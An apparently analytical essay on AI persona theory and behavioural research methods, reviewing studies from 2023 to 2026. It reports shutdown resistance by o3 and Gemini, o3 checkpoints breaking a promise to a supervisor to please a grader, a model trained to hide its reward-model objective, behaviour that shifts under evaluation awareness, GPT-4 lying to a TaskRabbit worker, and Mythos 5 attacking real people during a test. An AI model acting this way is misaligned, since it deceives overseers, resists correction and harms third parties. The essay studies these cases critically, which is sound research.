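A few training examples can change the Assistant quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the LLM initially gives a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious. A careful programmer hides a security flaw in code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with a hidden flaw, the probability of malice rises to about 34%, and after two it is about 96%. But if the user had openly asked for flawed code, both characters would probably have written it, so the probability of malice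 would stay near 1%.

Experiments have found that training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its broader behavior and sometimes does not. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts requested insecure code. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to claim that the United States had 38 states, the number in the late nineteenth century. This would be unexpected if training simply attached replies to prompts.

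Marks and colleagues predict that a model's default character will usually be recognizable, but that a small amount of training can change it in every context if the examples strongly suggest a different character. Conversation can also shift it. They cite a study of internal activations that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction along which models represent how much a speaker resembles an AI assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations sometimes moved the model away from the assistant end, and it behaved less like an assistant.

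One of their own experiments complicates the separation of predictor from character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks, flips a coin to choose between them and is about to report the result. Claude liked one task and disliked the other, which was harmful. The model had to write the user's words rather than the Assistant's, so a neutral predictor should give heads and tails about equal chances. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

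Training the Assistant had therefore changed what the LLM predicted for another character. Marks and colleagues could explain this in several ways. The LLM itself may have acquired the preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. Under any of these explanations, researchers can no longer assume that the predictor is neutral and only the character has preferences.

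Sometimes the assistant character disappears altogether. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a programming placeholder, the model continued as if it were in the middle of a Python script. This is close to the Python example of 2023, and it came from a chat model. A field limited to agent-like characters would exclude this case, though it shows when the assistant character stops controlling the output.

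Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the LLM has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the LLM is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They also describe a middle possibility. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the LLM might learn to play a character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system conceals what it knows although no character is lying, and a psychologist who examined each character separately would find nothing wrong.

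A commenter on Kulveit's post had suggested telling a mask from something deeper by checking which opportunities for scheming the model notices, since a character only playing a scheming AI should notice just those familiar from stories. An observation by Marks and colleagues fits this. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training had rewarded this goal.

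However, the persona selection model is hard to refute. LLMs have made some very unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the LLM's limited ability to portray a humanlike Assistant. This may be right, but if strange behavior counts as a bad portrayal and ordinary behavior as a good one, outputs alone can hardly count against the theory. Its predictions about training are a better test because researchers can make them before seeing the result.

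### A landscape that keeps changing

Feuillade--Montixi returned to the subject in 2026 with an account that has no fixed character. He imagines a conversation as a point in a space of meanings. At each step, the LLM uses the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one, which moves the point. He pictures the probabilities as a landscape with wells, or attractors, that pull the text toward certain behavior, such as being helpful or answering in the user's language. The LLM computes a new landscape after each token because the text has changed.

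In a base model the wells are shallow and short-lived, so the text wanders. He guesses that training on questions and answers keeps the landscape steady from one token to the next, and that training on human feedback puts particular wells in place and makes them hard to move. The picture comes from years of writing prompts, building systems around LLMs and testing their safeguards. He calls it a mental image, not a formalism, and hopes someone who knows more mathematics will define "state" and "step".

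In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from nearby starting points and then stays close to. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, because the text only gets longer. To find an attractor, a researcher first has to summarize the text by a property that can stabilize, such as its tone or the opinions in it. The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so the rule that turns a text into probabilities is fixed and only the text changes. This makes the constant recomputing less of a problem than it sounds.

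In a second post, *Three Properties for Alignment (and Why We’re Not Training Them)*, Feuillade--Montixi uses the picture to describe three properties developers should want in a model. "Red lines" are behaviors the model must never produce. "Embodiment" means the model closely follows a configuration, a part of its input that describes how it should behave. "Resilience" means the rest of the input can change the subject of the conversation but not the behavior. He thinks current models have weak forms of all three, partly because developers train for many competing aims at once.

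He would start from a base model and teach embodiment and resilience first. One exercise uses two conversations that have different configurations but end with the same question. The developer swaps the configurations and trains the model to answer each conversation as it answered the other before the swap. This should teach the model to follow its configuration even after twenty replies in a different manner. He would add red lines later, by training the model to replace each unacceptable character with the closest acceptable one instead of refusing.

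Feuillade--Montixi does not plan to run this training himself. A commenter doubted that developers could divide the many small, implicit rules they now teach into separate stages without conflicts, and Feuillade--Montixi agreed that this was unclear. The experiments with insecure code give his idea some indirect support, since models seem to treat behavior that a prompt openly requests differently from behavior they produce without being asked.

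The post also departs from what he wrote in 2023, when he and Dupuis stressed how easily a prompt could produce different characters, even from a chat model. He now complains that training reduces the base model's variety to one persona, so that "Every Claude sounds like Claude", and he wants developers to undo this.

### Models in conversation with each other

In June 2026, Ko and Geiping used measurements to look for attractors, meaning stable behavior that a conversation settles into whatever its topic. They had 7 LLMs debate 20 controversial topics in pairs, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with a different model. They tracked the style of each debate, the positions the models took, and the conversation's path through a representation space, where similar texts lie close together.

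Debates between copies of the same model settled into patterns specific to that model. In debates between different models, some drew their partners toward their own pattern more than their partners drew them. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, which picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Ko and Geiping concluded that such conversations are partly predictable from the models' individual attractors.

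This supports the general idea that models have characteristic behavior that their conversations tend to return to. It doesn't test Feuillade--Montixi's account of what happens at each token, or his guesses about what each kind of training does. Two copies of one model may also exaggerate each other's habits, so the pattern they reach may be stronger than anything a human user would see. And all 20 topics were subjects for debate, so a pattern that persists across them might not persist in other activities, such as writing code.

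The mixed debates are evidence for both sides of the 2023 argument. If the models had no stable character, they would have no recognizable pattern for a partner to adopt. But a model that takes on its partner's habits within one conversation has a character that depends partly on its partner, and the strength of this effect differs between models.

### How far character training reaches

Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team had long aimed at a complete account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now gives more attention to immediate safety problems and to describing model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of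 their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so its text may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

The narrow effects of character training seem to conflict with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example changed behavior everywhere. Bayes' rule may explain the difference. Hidden flaws in code are strong evidence of malice because a careful programmer rarely writes them. A thoughtful answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of good character, since a character that behaves well only when the subject is obviously ethics would give it too. If a consistently good character gives such an answer 95% of the time and the other character does so 90% of the time, ten such answers change the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.7. Developers would need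 examples on which the two characters behave differently. This explanation is a guess, and Lindsey's finding might instead mean that the persona selection model describes training less well than its supporters hoped.

The 2023 claim that a model has no single personality now looks too strong for chat models. They have a recognizable default character, and Claude's preferences affect the words it predicts for a user. But the advice Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis drew from the claim is still sound, because a trait that appears in one context may be missing in another. Lindsey's finding does not settle whether Claude has one character that training barely alters or several that appear in different situations. Researchers could test this by measuring the same trait in many unrelated tasks before and after the training. If Claude has one character, its behavior should already be consistent across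 the tasks before the training.

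## Tests of the behavioral method, 2024 to 2026

Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis recommended prompt branching, comparisons between checkpoints and long open-ended observation, and warned against personality questionnaires. Other researchers have since tried versions of all of these to answer their own questions. Although they weren't testing or continuing the 2023 proposal, their results are evidence about how well its methods work.

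### Questionnaires and behavior

A model's description of itself may be a poor guide to what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models two standard questionnaires and then a set of tasks. One questionnaire covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other self-regulation, or self-control in pursuing goals.

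Chat models seemed to have personalities when judged only by the questionnaires. Six chat models scored as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models they came from. Their answers also varied less from run to run on five of the six traits, and the traits correlated much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-control.

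Twelve chat models took the tasks, which came from experiments on people. In a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion attached. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human studies would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score a lot but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

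This is a good reason not to predict a model's conduct from a questionnaire, but models may still have stable traits. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected if answers and behavior were unrelated. This suggests that they are related, though often not in the way they are in people. Han and colleagues also analyzed each model separately, comparing its runs under different prompts and settings, whereas most human findings come from comparing different people. This is a bit like asking whether one person takes more risks on days when they call themselves outgoing. For the largest Qwen model, the links ran in the same direction as in people 82% of the time, clearly better than chance, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

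### Branching a shutdown test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. While working through math problems, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it, which looked like a survival instinct.

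In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler cause. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote after the shutdown message. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. They guessed that it failed because the setup left unclear which of two instructions mattered more. To test this, they changed the setup and ran each version 1,000 times.

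| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown message after the task is finished | 100% |

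The 7% makes the original behavior sound worse than it was, because anything except immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure. Many of the failures were attempts to submit answers early or save them. The last two rows are the clearest evidence against a survival motive. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and resisted after finishing the task as well as before. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clarified instructions in all 500 runs.

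This is close to the branching that Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis had in mind, though the investigators did not always change one thing at a time. The version that raised compliance from 84% to 100% also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. That instruction may account for some of the improvement. Even after 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, a standard rule of thumb allows a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, and that limit applies only to this setup.

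Palisade's results were less clear-cut. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that increasingly explicit instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. Palisade's clarified wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tried it in its own test. Later, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reported more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Compliance depended on the instruction's wording and position. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets up the model, than in the user's message, even though developers generally expect system prompts to carry more authority.

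Branching settled less about what the behavior means. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, which is what alignment researchers worry about. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning here, but developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that the model's reasoning concerned one unfinished task and was not evidence of a general drive to stay on. The commenter thought a general drive would consist of the same kind of reasoning applied to more tasks. They largely agree about what caused the resistance in the test but disagree about what more capable models will do, so testing further versions of the same prompt probably wouldn't resolve the dispute.

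### Comparing checkpoints of o3

Checkpoints were supposed to show when in training a behavior appears. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to know whether this teaches a model to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking.

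While the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers, so the researchers could not tell which a checkpoint was doing just by watching it work. Instead, they changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and trained another copy with the preferences reversed. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preference has more influence.

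The documents had to include both preferences. In early trials they described only one authority, and the models inferred that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

Most of the tests used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over training. This is a good control because later checkpoints should have responded more strongly to every authority if they had merely become better at absorbing documents.

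A more worrying test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. In terms of odds, the change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by

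(0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2.1 for the early checkpoint, and

(0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68 for the late one.

However, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents made it behave honestly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, which suggests that its good behavior would depend on who it thought was scoring it.

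Højmark and colleagues studied one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was weaker and less certain on two of their four main sets of tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, the study supports the 2023 claim that checkpoints can reveal how a tendency develops. Comparing the checkpoints' ordinary outputs would not have revealed this development, however, and outsiders could not have obtained the checkpoints, so researchers may also need other methods and special access.

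### Field study and the ape-language experiments

The 2023 defense of field study relied on Jane Goodall's years among chimpanzees. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) drew a warning from the experience of other people who had lived with chimpanzees. The paper came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee named Washoe like a child and teaching her sign language. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. But Terrace recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16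 signs long and mostly repeated a request for an orange. The field lost its funding after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test for bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Many experiments also lacked controls. A model that wavers when told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, which nobody would report as dangerous. The DeepMind shutdown experiments, from the same month, included controls of roughly this sort.

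These criticisms apply more to drawing conclusions from anecdotes than to looking for anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single examples can illustrate what a model does if researchers also report how often it happens and in what circumstances. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis likewise wanted exploration to lead to experiments, though the parrot post would have fallen short of this standard. Terrace's remedy is also much easier to apply to language models than it was to Nim, because every conversation is already a transcript, and a researcher who suspects that a hint produced the behavior can remove the hint and run the conversation again.

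A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized studies replied that controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, but matter less when the aim is to find a failure. If a developer believes that its model always follows its rules, one transcript of the model breaking a rule is enough to prove the developer wrong. This is correct, but although such a transcript can help developers find problems to fix, it doesn't establish how worrying those problems are.

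They disagreed more about whether to describe models as wanting or pretending things. Summerfield and colleagues compared an LLM to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show a desire to hurt people. The researcher answered that this is a reason to use such words, because they can describe the character, and most users deal with the assistant character. Both can be right, in which case an experimenter has to show that a contrived story brings out the assistant's usual character rather than giving the model a different part to play.

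Summerfield and colleagues conceded that the analogy with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because language models' abilities, unlike Washoe's, grow every few months. A study that takes a year to include every possible control may describe models that few people still use.

### Combining behavior with internals

In 2024 Feuillade--Montixi gave a further argument for studying behavior, based on emergence, the appearance of properties in a large system that its parts do not have. A single water molecule doesn't flow. Even someone who knew everything about the molecules, he wrote, would have to simulate huge numbers of them to predict what a body of water will do. He thought the same was probably true of LLMs, and that interpretability researchers were wrong to hope that a full account of the components would be enough. He wanted research at several levels, from small parts of simple models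 to behavior that users discover by chance, with each level informing the others.

Feuillade--Montixi's water analogy supports a slightly different argument from the one he made. Engineers predict water's flow without simulating molecules, using equations for pressure and speed that physicists knew before they understood molecules well. If LLM behavior has similar regularities, researchers could discover them through psychology without waiting for interpretability, but the analogy doesn't show that it has any. A commenter compared the two approaches to medicine, where trial and error has produced many drugs but mRNA vaccines required knowledge of cell biochemistry. Feuillade--Montixi agreed that low-level knowledge can matter, but answered that he still wouldn't bet humanity's future on a vaccine nobody had tested in practice.

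Anthropic tried a mixture of methods in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (systems that score replies during training) favor, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find it.

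Conversations could reveal odd habits, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes, but no obvious reason for them. Tools for reading the activations pointed to reward models, and searches of the training data found documents describing what those models supposedly liked. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which was more important. A single failure is also weak evidence that behavior alone can't be enough, and the researchers did find a behavioral method that worked. The model didn't reveal its secret when responding as the assistant, but it could reveal it when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. Someone who thought of the model as having one personality would have been less likely to try that.

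Internal evidence can also reveal what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, was already visible in the shutdown experiments. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Such suspicion was common by late 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

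Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis had counted exact replay among the great advantages of studying LLMs. It doesn't help here, because repeating the same text also repeats any signs that it is a test. The model keeps no memory of earlier runs, but it can still detect those signs because it learned what tests look like during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it detects signs of a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects them in 96% of a researcher's runs, the measured rate of misbehavior will be about 1.4%. More runs will make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate in ordinary use. If the model detects signs of a test 5% of the time in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 9.6%.

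An incident in July 2026 exposed another difficulty with replay. During an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated. This was now true, unlike in July, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

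Branching can at least measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and tested one line in one environment, and peralice called the results very tentative.

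A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may matter more than the fact that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that merely telling a model about an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. This could explain the result with Fable 5.2, because the added line identified the benchmark as a benchmark and also hinted at what it measured.

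In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

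All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose for a test. Some of it may come from differences between the tasks, since a test can only approximate a real situation. OpenAI now tracks this gap. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring of models in use, which is closer than any other work since 2023 to observing chimpanzees in the wild.
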